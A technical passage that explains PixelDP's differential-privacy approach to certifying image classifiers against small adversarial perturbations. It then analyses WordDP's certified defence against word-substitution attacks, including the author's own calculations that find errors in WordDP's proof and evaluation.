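$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\;\Delta L}{\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon\le 1 .$$

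For noise added directly to the picture, Δ = 1. With ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and L = 0.1, the formula gives σ ≈ 0.25, about a quarter of the range from black to white. Because ε is restricted to at most 1, this amount of noise with δ = 0.05 cannot certify a prediction against an attack larger than 0.1, even when every noisy copy gets the same label.

The noise can also go inside the network. Call the layers before the noise g and the layers after it h, so that the network computes h(g(x) + noise). The sensitivity Δ is the most that the output of g can change per unit of change in the picture, so an attack of size L moves that output by at most ΔL. Noise calibrated to ΔL makes g(x) + noise private. By post-processing, the final scores are private too, whatever h does, provided that h receives no information about x that bypasses the noise. Skip connections, which carry values past several layers,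 therefore must not cross the noise layer.

Sensitivity is easy to compute for a first layer that only multiplies and adds. The l1 sensitivity Δ is the largest sum of the absolute values of the weights that multiply any one input value. For l2, Δ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Deeper in the network, the usual method multiplies the sensitivities of successive layers, and the bound gets looser with each layer. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early.

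Training can also make fixed noise ineffective by enlarging the weights before it, so that the signal becomes much larger than the noise. PixelDP prevents this by rescaling the first layer during training to keep its sensitivity at or below 1. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without such a limit. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and use attention blocks to relate the patches to one another. When the noise was added after the first attention block, accuracy on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, stayed close to that of the noise-free model at every noise level. Training had compensated for the noise, and without a bound on the sensitivity the model had no certificate.

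Overestimating the sensitivity causes the opposite problem, because the rescaling then shrinks the signal more than necessary. PixelDP's l1 formula for convolution layers adds up the weights at every position of a filter, which is right when the filter slides over the picture and each pixel is multiplied by the weights at every position. A vision transformer cuts the picture into separate patches, so each pixel is multiplied by the weights at only one position. In one trained model with a true sensitivity of 1, PixelDP's formula gave 14. At the lowest noise level, Yan and colleagues' transformer reached 29% accuracy with this formula and 71% with the exact sensitivity on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

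To avoid retraining Inception from scratch for ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues put the noise in an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its own input, and placed it in front of Inception. They then trained Inception briefly on the autoencoder's output. The proof covers whatever comes after the noise, so another classifier can replace Inception. Yan and colleagues used a vision transformer instead. At a construction size of 0.1 (the attack size that sets the amount of noise), Gaussian noise reduced accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for Inception and 4.2 for the transformer.

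### Estimating the averages by sampling

PixelDP estimates the expected scores by running the network n times with fresh noise and averaging the results. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average of bounded numbers, gives the margin of error. With K classes and a chosen confidence level η, every true average lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2K}{1-\eta}}$$

of its estimate, with probability at least η. To be safe, the check subtracts this margin from the top score and adds it to all the others.

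The table applies the bound to the example, with estimates of 0.8 and 0.1, ten classes, 95% confidence and Laplace noise of scale 0.25.

| Noisy copies | Margin of error | Largest ε | Certified l1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.173 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.100 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Exact averages | 0 | 1.04 | 0.26 |

The number of classes matters much less than the number of copies. Going from ten classes to ImageNet's 1,000 raises the margin for 300 copies only from 0.100 to 0.133.

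Lecuyer and colleagues found that about 300 copies were usually enough to certify a prediction. This took 0.42 seconds per picture, versus 0.01 seconds for a single run. Only 25 copies were enough to find the most likely label without certifying it. On CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues found that going from 300 copies to 1,000 changed ordinary accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point but raised certified accuracy at an l2 size of 0.05 from 51.7% to 56.3%.

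Counting votes can give better certificates than averaging scores. If the winning class for each copy scores 1 and the rest score 0, the outputs are still between 0 and 1, so the proof applies unchanged. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a method for yes-or-no counts, gives a smaller margin of error than Hoeffding's inequality. Voting also tends to widen the gap between the top class and the others. Lecuyer and colleagues found that voting raised certified accuracy but slightly lowered accuracy under actual attacks.

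The certificate concerns the expected score, which is a fixed number for each picture. The privacy of a single run limits how far an attack can move that number. Doing 300 runs only measures the number more accurately and does not weaken the guarantee. That many runs would be a serious problem for someone trying to keep the picture secret, since anyone who saw 300 noisy versions of it could average away much of the noise.

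The sampling error is the chance that the estimates are so far off that the check passes when it should not. It is separate from δ, although both can look like a probability of failure. In Yan and colleagues' main experiments they had the same value, since δ was 0.05 and the confidence level was 95%. The user can make the sampling error as small as they like by using more copies. An attacker can exploit it only by submitting the same picture many times until a bad sample turns up, or by controlling the random numbers.

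A positive δ adds no chance of error to the certificate. Scores are at most 1, so events with a total probability of δ can change an average by at most δ, and the condition already includes this amount. If the averages were known exactly, the certificate would be certain even with a positive δ. So δ can be much larger here than in a database, where a procedure few people would call private, one that published each person's full record with probability 5%, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.05.

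The choice of δ affects the radius. For a fixed amount of noise, a smaller δ reduces the last term of the condition but increases ε. When Yan and colleagues lowered δ from 0.05 to 0.01 with 300 copies, certified accuracy at an l2 size of 0.05 fell from 51.7% to 47.8%.

### Accuracy, certified and under attack

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on five image datasets: ImageNet, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They used a ResNet, a deep network with skip connections, for CIFAR and SVHN, and a small convolutional network for MNIST. The table gives ordinary accuracy for Gaussian noise at three construction sizes, measured in l2 distance with pixel values from 0 to 1.

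| Dataset | No noise | Built for 0.1 | Built for 0.3 | Built for 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.5% | 68.3% | 57.7% | 37.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 62.4% | 44.3% | 22.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 70.9% | 44.3% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 93.1% | 79.6% | 28.2% |
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 11% |

At a construction size of 0.1, the noise lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on ImageNet and 8.5 on CIFAR-10. The paper's opening summary swaps these two figures. Without noise during training, certified accuracy was close to zero.

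The summary gives a certified accuracy of 60% for l2 attacks up to 0.1 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The detailed ImageNet result is 59% for attacks up to 0.09. A network built for attacks up to 0.3 had a certified accuracy of 40% at 0.2. More noise lowers certified accuracy for small attacks but raises it for large ones, so the best amount depends on the attack size that matters. On CIFAR-10, the network built for attacks up to 0.1 had the highest certified accuracy for attack sizes between 0.03 and 0.14.

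An l2 distance of 0.1 is very small. It lets an attacker change a single pixel value by about 25 steps out of 255. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 268,203 values in one of these ImageNet pictures, each value moves by about a twentieth of a step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record.

Certificates can also show which predictions to trust. On CIFAR-10, more than 60% of the pictures had a certified radius of at least 0.05, and the predictions for these pictures were 93.9% accurate. Lecuyer and colleagues suggest that a system could act on such predictions and pass the rest to a person.

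PixelDP can use either Laplace or Gaussian noise to defend against l1 attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a construction size of 0.1, Laplace noise gave a certified accuracy of 73% at an l1 size of 0.19, compared with 65.4% for Gaussian noise. With a construction size of 0.3, Gaussian noise was better by about 1.5 percentage points.

Lecuyer and colleagues also compared PixelDP with an earlier certified defence by Wong and Kolter. They ran a strong known attack with an l2 size of 0.5 on 1,000 SVHN test pictures, and report that PixelDP labelled 55% correctly and the earlier method 17%. These figures measure accuracy under that attack, not certified accuracy, so a better attack could lower both.

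The comparison also favours PixelDP in two ways. PixelDP used a ResNet, while Wong and Kolter's method could handle only a small network, with 79.6% accuracy before any attack. Wong and Kolter also designed their method for l-infinity attacks, and against such attacks of size 0.03 it kept 32.7% accuracy, while PixelDP kept 22.8%. The gap in certified accuracy was larger. Wong and Kolter certified 59.3% of SVHN pictures at an l-infinity size of 0.01. Changing all 3,072 values in a picture by 0.01 moves it an l2 distance of about 0.55, while PixelDP reached a similar certified accuracy only at an l2 distance of 0.1.

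PixelDP's networks withstood known attacks much larger than those it could certify. The ImageNet network built for attacks of size 0.1 kept more than 60% accuracy under an l2 attack of size 0.5, which reduced the undefended network to 11%. Some of this gap may come from weaknesses in the attack, but the proof is also loose. Yan and colleagues compared two versions of a vision transformer, each about 81% accurate on CIFAR-10. The version with Gaussian noise on the picture and the certificate of Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 75.8% at an l2 size of 0.05. The version with Laplace noise after the first layer and PixelDP's condition reached 51.7%. The noise also differed in type and position, so the proof may not account for the whole difference.

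Researchers have kept using privacy theory because it can combine several random steps into one guarantee. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020) adds noise to both the input and a hidden layer, and also protects the training data. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) uses one noisy copy of a picture to find the parts that matter and a second to classify them. It replaces ε and δ with a more detailed measure of privacy, which recovers the radius of Cohen and colleagues exactly. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to a diffusion model, which turns pure noise into a picture over many steps.

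PixelDP's condition does not require the random step to add noise to numbers. Lecuyer and colleagues note that the method could also cover changes to word counts or to categories. The exponential mechanism can choose among whole sentences, and a later method, WordDP, combines it with PixelDP's condition.

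## WordDP: sampling substituted sentences with the exponential mechanism

A text defence modelled on PixelDP needs a private random step that operates on words. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) proposed the exponential mechanism for this step in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*. Their method, WordDP, randomly draws altered versions of a sentence, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and averages the class scores.

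### Why a selection rule suits words

Adding noise to a pixel makes it slightly lighter or darker, but nothing similar works for a word. If a program numbered words alphabetically and added noise to the numbers, "good" would turn into "goose" far more often than into "excellent". Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Text-CRS* that the l1 and l2 norms fail for the same reason, because plain words have no numerical relationship from which to measure a distance.

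Adding noise to a word's embedding usually moves it to a point between words. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) note in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* that such a point is hard to turn back into a real word. A classifier can be trained on these noisy embeddings, and Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to embeddings to certify against inserted words. This works only if the classifier takes embeddings as input. WordDP gives the classifier real sentences, so it needs no access to the classifier's inner workings.

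The exponential mechanism needs only a score for each candidate sentence, so it never has to measure a distance between words.

### From a sentence to a certificate

Every word has a synonym set, which includes the word itself. Wang and colleagues assume that every word in a synonym set has that same set as its own, and suggest building the sets from GloVe, a public collection of word embeddings. The user chooses L, the largest number of words the attacker may replace. Let S(L) be the set of sentences that result from replacing at most L words of the input X with synonyms; this set includes X itself.

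S(L) is both the perturbation set and the candidate set. Sentences that an attacker makes by inserting, deleting or reordering words fall outside it. Zhang and colleagues note this limitation for both WordDP and SAFER, an earlier certified defence that also uses random synonyms.

Let f(X) be the list of class scores that the base classifier gives to X. The score of a candidate X′ is

$$u(X')=\exp\bigl(-\lVert f(X')-f(X)\rVert_1\bigr).$$

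The norm adds up the changes in all the class scores. A candidate that leaves the prediction unchanged therefore scores 1, and the score falls as the prediction moves away. Wang and colleagues wanted to favour sentences with little effect on the prediction. They take the norm to lie between 0 and 1, so that u lies between 1/e and 1, and they state the sensitivity as the width of that range, Δ = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632. (The norm can actually reach 2, which is one of several faults in the proof.)

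The mechanism then picks X′ with probability

$$P(X')=\frac{1}{\rho}\exp\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,u(X')}{2\Delta}\right),$$

where ρ is the normaliser over S(L).

This choice is close to uniform. Because Δ equals the whole stated range of the score, the best candidate is at most e^(ε/2) times as likely as the worst, a factor of 1.65 for ε = 1. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gives 255 words as the average length of reviews in IMDB, a standard film-review dataset. If each word has three alternatives and L = 5, a review of that length has about 2.1 trillion candidates, more than 99% of them with exactly five replacements, so the mechanism will almost never return the original review.

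WordDP runs the base classifier on each sentence it draws and averages the class scores. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the classifier's output has the same ε as the choice of sentence, and PixelDP's condition applies with δ = 0. If, after allowing for sampling error, the top class's average is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's, WordDP certifies that replacing up to L words cannot change the label.

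In PixelDP, a larger attack means a larger ε for the same noise. WordDP counts every pair of sentences in S(L) as neighbours, however many words they differ in, so the condition is the same for L = 40 as for L = 5. L matters only because it changes the averages.

### A sentence with four candidates

If "great" has one synonym, "fine", "movie" has one synonym, "film", and L = 2, then the input "A great movie" has a candidate set of four sentences. In the table, the classifier scores for the class "positive" are invented, and the other values are calculated for ε = 0.5.

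| Candidate | "Positive" score | Total change in scores | u | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great movie | 0.95 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.485 | 26.9% |
| A great film | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 1.430 | 25.9% |
| A fine movie | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.741 | 1.340 | 24.3% |
| A fine film | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 1.271 | 23.0% |

The total change is twice the fall in the "positive" score, because the "negative" score rises by the same amount. Weighting the classifier's scores by the probabilities gives averages of 0.843 for "positive" and 0.157 for "negative", a ratio of 5.4. The condition requires a ratio above e^(2 × 0.5) ≈ 2.72, so the label passes.

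With ε = 1, the averages would barely change, to 0.849 and 0.151, but the required ratio would rise to 7.39, so the label would fail. A larger ε makes the original sentence only slightly more likely to be drawn, but requires a much bigger lead.

Whether the label passes also depends on the number of draws. With two classes and 95% confidence, 100 draws give a margin of error of 0.148. Even if the estimates were exactly right, the check would compare 0.695 with 0.305, and the label would fail at ε = 0.5. With 1,000 draws, the margin is 0.047 and the label passes.

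### Uniform draws with weights

Filling in the probability column requires running the classifier on all four sentences before drawing the first one. Running it on every candidate for the 255-word review would take about 67 years at a thousand sentences per second. With L = 40, there are about 10^66 candidates.

Wang and colleagues therefore use what they call a simulated exponential mechanism. It runs the classifier once on the input X, then draws n sentences uniformly at random from S(L). A program can do this without listing the set by randomly choosing how many words to replace, which ones, and with what, as long as the probabilities at each step make every sentence equally likely. The classifier scores each drawn sentence, and comparing the result with f(X) gives u, which determines the weight exp(εu/(2Δ)). WordDP multiplies the sentence's class scores by this weight and adds up the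 results over the n draws. The procedure takes n + 1 runs of the classifier, whatever the size of S(L).

The weights make up for the uniform draws. Under uniform drawing, each sentence turns up with probability 1/|S(L)|, so the expected weighted score of a class is

$$\frac{1}{|S(L)|}\sum_{X'\in S(L)}\exp\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,u(X')}{2\Delta}\right)f(X')=\frac{\rho}{|S(L)|}\times(\text{the average under exact sampling}).$$

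The factor ρ/|S(L)| is the average weight. It is the same for every class, so it cancels when the condition compares two classes, and its value isn't needed. This technique is called importance sampling.

In the four-sentence example, the average weight is 1.382. The expected weighted scores are 1.165 for "positive" and 0.217 for "negative". They no longer add up to 1, but their ratio is still 5.4.

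An actual run would use a sample. Suppose four uniform draws give "A great film" twice and "A fine film" and "A great movie" once each. The weighted scores add up to 4.875 for "positive" and 0.742 for "negative", or 86.8% and 13.2% of the total, compared with true values of 84.3% and 15.7%. This takes five runs of the classifier, which doesn't reduce the work when there are only four candidates, but it would still take only five if there were 2 trillion.

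This shortcut would not be allowed if the goal were privacy. An organisation that uses the exponential mechanism to protect its data publishes the option it draws, and anyone who sees that option can infer things about the data, so it must come from exactly the distribution that the privacy proof covers. WordDP publishes none of the sentences it draws. Wang and colleagues argue that the certificate depends only on the average scores, so the sentences needn't be private as long as another way of drawing them gives an equivalent average.

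### Tests on film reviews and news

Wang and colleagues tested WordDP on IMDB, a set of reviews labelled positive or negative, and on AG News, a set of news articles in four classes. The base classifier was a single-layer LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. It labelled 88.4% of the IMDB texts and 91.8% of the AG News texts correctly. They trained it on ordinary texts for several passes through the data, then on texts with random substitutions.

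The attacks used PWWS, a method by Ren and colleagues. For each word in a text, PWWS finds the synonym that most reduces the classifier's score for the correct class. It also measures how much that score falls when the word is hidden. It then replaces words one at a time, starting with those for which both effects are large, until the label changes. In Ren and colleagues' tests, PWWS cut the accuracy of an LSTM on IMDB from 84.9% to 2.0% while replacing 3.4% of the words.

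Wang and colleagues report four measures:

| Measure | Texts it covers | Share it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Certified ratio | Clean test texts | Certified |
| Certified accuracy | Clean test texts | Certified and correctly labelled |
| Conventional accuracy | Clean or attacked texts | Correctly labelled |
| Conditional accuracy | Attacked versions of certified texts | Correctly labelled |

Conditional accuracy is their own addition. It checks whether certified predictions survive a real attack.

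Raising ε lowered certified accuracy, which on IMDB approached zero at about ε = 1.5. At that value, with two classes, the top class's average must exceed 95% even before the allowance for sampling error. Conditional accuracy rose with ε, which Wang and colleagues attribute to less randomness in the prediction. The settings that do best on attacked texts therefore certify fewer texts. For L = 20 and L = 40, WordDP could still beat SAFER on both certified ratio and conditional accuracy.

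The effect of L is harder to interpret. On AG News, a larger L mostly gave higher certified accuracy, even though the certificate then covers more replacements. Wang and colleagues suggest that more substitutions add randomness, which makes the outputs harder to tell apart. In another experiment, with attacks of up to 40 replacements, they report that a larger L lowered certified accuracy because it made the condition harder to meet. These explanations imply opposite effects, and the paper doesn't reconcile them.

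With L fixed at 40, WordDP unexpectedly did better when the attacker could replace more words. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the PWWS attack, whose examples with many changes are hard to produce but easy to defend against. Their explanation is consistent with the fact that PWWS stops as soon as the label flips.

Wang's doctoral thesis, *Towards the Robustness of Deep Learning Systems Against Adversarial Examples* (2022), repeats the tests with BERT, a large pre-trained language model, and finds similar trends. This time the classifier was not trained on substituted sentences, and Wang reports that SAFER's certified accuracy was close to zero. The *SAFER* paper reports 87.35% for BERT on IMDB after fine-tuning on substituted sentences, so the missing training probably accounts for much of the gap.

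The thesis also describes a variant without certificates. It raises ε to 10 and reverses the score, so that sentences that change the prediction a lot are more likely to be sampled. Wang reasons that most sentences around an attacked text are harmless, so the ones classified differently from it are likely to have the right label.

### The comparison with other defences

Wang and colleagues compare WordDP with three other defences and with no defence. One of these defences, Jia and colleagues' interval bound propagation (IBP), bounds the values the network can compute. Another, Zhou and colleagues' Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), mixes each word's embedding with those of its synonyms and averages the predictions.

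| Method | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| IBP | 72.2% | 82.3% |
| DNE | 82.3% | 90.9% |
| SAFER | 72.7% | 64.7% |
| WordDP | 97.2% | 71.9% |

WordDP has the best result on IMDB by a wide margin, and on AG News it beats SAFER but not IBP or DNE. However, the WordDP figures are its highest conditional accuracy at any setting, while the figures for the other methods are ordinary accuracy on attacked texts. Conditional accuracy leaves out every text that WordDP failed to certify, which is how WordDP can reach 97.2% on IMDB with a classifier that labels only 88.4% of unattacked reviews correctly.

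The figures for IBP and DNE match those Zhou and colleagues published for a two-layer LSTM under PWWS. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 randomly chosen test texts, including ones the model got wrong before any attack. DNE's accuracy on IMDB was 88.2% on clean reviews and 82.3% under attack, so about 93% of its correct predictions stayed correct. The same calculation gives 94% for IBP on IMDB, and 99% for DNE and 98% for IBP on AG News. By this rough measure, WordDP's lead over DNE on IMDB shrinks from 15 percentage points to about 4, and its deficit on AG News grows.

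Another result from Zhou and colleagues makes the 97.2% look high. One of their baselines replaces every word with a random synonym and averages the predictions over 16 copies. WordDP does something similar for up to L words, with weights that differ by a factor of at most about 2 over the range of ε it can use. Under PWWS, this baseline's accuracy on IMDB was only 37.7%. WordDP's fewer replacements and the restriction to certified texts may each explain part of the difference. The attacks may also have been weaker. Wang and colleagues write that they reran SAFER "on the adversarial examples", which suggests that they used a fixed set of attacked texts instead of searching for new ones against each defence.

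The comparison lists SAFER at 72.7% on IMDB, but *SAFER* reports a certified accuracy of 81.16% there with a convolutional network, even when the attacker may replace every word. Apart from sampling error, accuracy under a permitted attack cannot be lower than certified accuracy, so the 72.7% must come from a weaker model or from attacks that use words outside SAFER's synonym lists.

Mismatched synonym lists could also affect WordDP. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and also swaps names for other names, whereas Wang and colleagues suggest GloVe for WordDP's synonym sets. On AG News, WordDP reportedly labeled close to 100% of clean texts correctly, but even at the best setting, only 71.9% of the attacked versions of certified texts got the right label. The two numbers should be close if the certificates were valid and the attacks stayed inside the permitted set.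 Either some attacks used words that the certificates did not cover, or some of the certificates were wrong.

WordDP took 6.25 seconds to certify a text on IMDB and SAFER took 230.35, which makes WordDP 37 times as fast. On AG News the times were 3.21 and 96.68 seconds, a factor of 30. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the time SAFER spends computing how far the synonym sets of different words overlap. These overlaps depend only on the words, not the surrounding text, so a program could compute them once for the whole vocabulary and look them up afterwards. Some of WordDP's advantage may therefore come from the way SAFER was implemented.

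### Clean accuracy near 100%

Wang and colleagues report that WordDP's accuracy on clean texts is close to 100% on both IMDB and AG News. This is puzzling because the LSTM itself labels only 88.4% of IMDB texts and 91.8% of AG News texts correctly, and averaging over substituted sentences is unlikely to correct nearly all of a classifier's mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues averaged an LSTM's predictions over random synonyms, its clean accuracy fell from 89.8% to 89.7% on IMDB and from 92.5% to 92.1% on AG News.

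The most likely explanation is that the LSTM already labelled the test texts correctly. Ren and colleagues define an adversarial example only for a text that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, because otherwise there is no correct label to overturn. If Wang and colleagues built their test set from such texts, the undefended LSTM would score 100% on the clean versions, and WordDP would stay close to that. Wang and colleagues do not say that they selected texts this way.

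If the certified accuracies are shares of only the texts that the LSTM classifies correctly, they need to be scaled down before they are compared with results for a whole test set. A certified accuracy of 80% on IMDB would then correspond to about 71% of all the reviews.

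## Testing the WordDP guarantee

Mistakes in privacy proofs, and in the code that implements them, are "surprisingly common" and can be very hard to detect, according to *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022). In its example, an attack showed with 99.9999999% confidence that a network trained on handwritten digits did not meet its claimed guarantee of ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001. In *When differential privacy meets NLP*, Habernal (2021) proved that ADePT, a system for rewriting text privately, was not differentially private and that its true sensitivity was at least six times the stated value.

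Nobody seems to have published a comparable check of WordDP. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) restates the guarantee without objection, and Zhang and colleagues criticise only WordDP's scope and its assumption that synonyms are uniformly distributed. The four checks in this section are therefore original calculations from the definitions in the WordDP paper. The paper's appendix doesn't address them, because its proofs assume that the random step is private. Wang's thesis repeats the main argument unchanged. No correction or public code seems to exist.

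### Candidates that change with the text

The proof for the exponential mechanism holds only if all neighbouring inputs share the same candidate set. WordDP builds its candidate set S(L) around the text it receives. After an attack, it therefore draws from sentences within L replacements of the attacked text, many of which are more than L replacements from the original.

This can break a certificate, as a small example shows. A text has ten words, each with two forms, and L = 1. The base classifier gives class A a score of 1 if at most one word differs from the clean text, and otherwise gives class B a score of 1. The clean text has 11 candidates: itself and the ten versions with one word replaced. All 11 get the label A, so B's average is zero and WordDP certifies the text at any ε. With 1,000 draws and ε = 1, the text also passes easily after the allowance for sampling error.

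Now the attacker replaces one word. The attacked text also has 11 candidates. Two of them get the label A: the attacked text itself and the clean text, which WordDP reaches by reversing the replacement. The other nine have two replaced words, so they get the label B. At ε = 1, a candidate has a weight of about 2.21 if its label matches the input's and about 1.11 if it doesn't.

| Input | Candidates labelled A | Candidates labelled B | Weighted total for A | Weighted total for B |
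|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 11 | 0 | 24.3 | 0 |
| One word replaced | 2 | 9 | 4.4 | 10.0 |

B now has 69% of the total, so one permitted replacement has flipped a certified label. The same happens at every ε below about 2.2, which includes every ε at which WordDP certified any IMDB reviews. The base classifier here is contrived, but the theorem is supposed to hold for every base classifier.

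A sentence with two replaced words has zero probability when the input is the clean text and a positive probability when the input is the attacked one, which no finite ε allows. Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*, met the same obstacle when trying to pick the most popular items from an enormous list while looking only at the items currently at the top. One user's data can move an item into or out of that group, which they say makes pure differential privacy (δ = 0) impossible. They use a noisy threshold that almost always keeps borderline items out of the result, and a small δ covers the exceptions.

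Allowing a small δ would not make WordDP's guarantee hold, because an attack changes most of the candidates. In the ten-word example, δ would have to be at least 0.69. The problem is worse for longer texts. If an attacker replaces five words in a 255-word review, with three alternatives per word and L = 5, only about one in 90,000 of the attacked review's candidates is also a candidate for the original.

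### What a shared candidate set requires

The objection doesn't apply if every text in the perturbation set has the same candidates, and Wang and colleagues may have had this in mind. They define their version of privacy for any two sentences in a single S(L), and in their notation a candidate's score depends on that set rather than on the input. But a program that receives an attacked text has no record of which words the attacker replaced, so it cannot rebuild the set around the clean text.

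If L covers every replaceable word, S(L) contains every combination of synonyms, so the set is the same whichever member the program starts from. The ten-word text has 1,024 combinations. With L = 9, each set lacks only the sentence in which all ten words differ from the input. A δ of about 0.002 would cover that difference, but a δ that small is not enough when L = 1, as we saw.

Sharing also depends on the synonym lists. If "good" has "fine" on its list and "fine" has "okay", then "good" must have "okay" as well. Otherwise, replacing "good" with "fine" would change the options for that position. Wang and colleagues assume that lists match like this, but lists of nearest neighbours in an embedding such as GloVe may not, because "fine" can be close to both "good" and "okay" while those two are too far apart to be on each other's lists. Merging lists that have a word in common would fix this,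 though a chain of near-synonyms could then join words with quite different meanings.

The largest value of L in the tests was 40, and how often that covers a whole text depends on the dataset. AG News texts averaged 45 words in Wang and colleagues' data, and some of those words presumably have no synonyms, so 40 replacements probably cover many of these texts completely. IMDB reviews averaged 270 words, so for a typical review the sets at L = 40 are far from shared and the certificate has no valid proof.

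The program could also get a shared set with a small L by fixing L positions in advance, such as every tenth word, and replacing words only there. The certificate would then cover only attacks on those positions, so it would be of little use against an attacker who can choose others.

### Sensitivity, sampling error and the normaliser

The other three checks apply even when all the texts share one set.

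Wang and colleagues take the l1 distance between two lists of class scores to be at most 1. Suppose the classifier is certain of A for one sentence and certain of B for another. The lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the distance is |1 − 0| + |0 − 1| = 2. The score u can therefore fall to e^(−2) ≈ 0.135 instead of 1/e ≈ 0.368, and its sensitivity can be 1 − e^(−2) ≈ 0.865 instead of 0.632. The ratio of these sensitivities is

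$$\frac{1-e^{-2}}{1-e^{-1}}=1+\frac1e\approx1.37 .$$

Because WordDP divides by the smaller number, its true ε can be 1.37 times the stated one. At a stated ε of 1, PixelDP's condition should require a lead of about 15.4 rather than 7.39. Halving the l1 distance in the definition of u would make the stated sensitivity correct. The error may not have affected the IMDB experiments, because Wang and colleagues trained that network with binary cross-entropy. Programmers usually pair this loss with a single output between 0 and 1, which can change by at most 1.

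The allowance for sampling error is also too small. WordDP uses the form of Hoeffding's inequality for numbers between 0 and 1, but applies it to class scores multiplied by weights that reach 2.2 at ε = 1. The margin of error grows in proportion to the range of the numbers, so at ε = 1 it should be 2.2 times as wide. Getting back to the stated margin would take nearly five times as many draws.

A larger problem is that the certification check may have applied the margin of error for an average to a sum. The printed formula for the prediction adds up the weighted scores of the n draws without dividing by n. This could be a slip in the notation, but a result in the appendix suggests that the check did use sums. With L = 9 and ε = 1, WordDP certified about 55% of IMDB texts, and the figure was practically the same for 10 draws as for 1,000. If the check had used averages, no text could have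 passed with ten draws. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.47, so the top class would need a weighted average above 3.9 even if the runner-up scored zero, and no weighted average can exceed 2.2.

The 55% would make sense if the check compared totals. The total for ten draws can reach 22, so subtracting 0.47 makes little difference, and with 1,000 draws it makes even less. If this is what happened, the experiments made almost no allowance for sampling error, and some texts may have passed by chance. The fix is to divide the total by n and every weight by the largest possible weight, so that all the numbers lie between 0 and 1. Neither step changes which class scores highest.

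The last check concerns the normaliser ρ. To carry the guarantee over from exact sampling to uniform draws, Wang and colleagues multiply the averages for two inputs by the same factor, ρ/|S(L)|. But the weights depend on the input's class scores, so each input has its own ρ. In the earlier example with four candidates and ε = 0.5, the weights add up to 5.53 for the input "A great movie" and to 5.44 for "A fine film". The difference is small here, but it invalidates this step of the proof.

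### Half the exponent is enough

For a shared candidate set, a shorter argument avoids the normaliser and gives a better result. Let w_X(Z) be the weight of candidate Z when the input is X, and let f(Z) be the base classifier's class score for Z. WordDP's expected weighted score for a class is the plain average of w_X(Z) × f(Z) over all the candidates. An attack changes X and therefore the weights, but not the candidates or their class scores.

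With the correct sensitivity, u changes by at most Δ, so each weight changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). An average of non-negative terms cannot change by a larger factor than its terms do. The attack can therefore divide the top class's result by at most e^(ε/2) and multiply a rival's by at most e^(ε/2). If s₁ and s₂ are the results for the top class and the runner-up on the input, the label cannot change as long as

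$$s_1>e^{\varepsilon}s_2 .$$

WordDP requires the top score to be more than e^(2ε) times the rival's. Part of that factor comes from allowing for a change in the normaliser twice, once when the top score falls and once when the rival's rises. This allowance is unnecessary because the normaliser divides both scores by the same number, so it cannot affect which is larger.

With two classes, these conditions require the top class to have at least the following averages, before allowing for sampling error. The middle column keeps WordDP's stated sensitivity of 0.632 and corrects for it by using a true ε of 1.37 times the stated ε.

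| Stated ε | WordDP's condition, e^(2ε) | New condition, stated sensitivity | New condition, correct sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.665 | 0.622 |
| 1.0 | 0.881 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| 1.5 | 0.953 | 0.886 | 0.818 |

Even with the wrong sensitivity, the necessary lead is e^(1.37ε), less than the e^(2ε) that WordDP requires. So for a shared set, any certificate that passes WordDP's test is valid despite the mistakes about sensitivity and the normaliser, provided that the sampling error is handled correctly. The new condition also certifies more texts. "A great movie" failed at ε = 1 because the ratio of its averages was 5.6 and WordDP required 7.39. L covers both replaceable words, so the set is shared, and the new condition requires a ratio of only 3.93 with the wrong sensitivity or 2.72 with the correct one.

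### Bounded range

This saving is an instance of bounded range, a general property of the exponential mechanism that Durfee and Rogers introduced and Dong and colleagues studied further. A procedure M has ε-bounded range if, for all neighbouring inputs x and x′ and any two outcomes r and r′,

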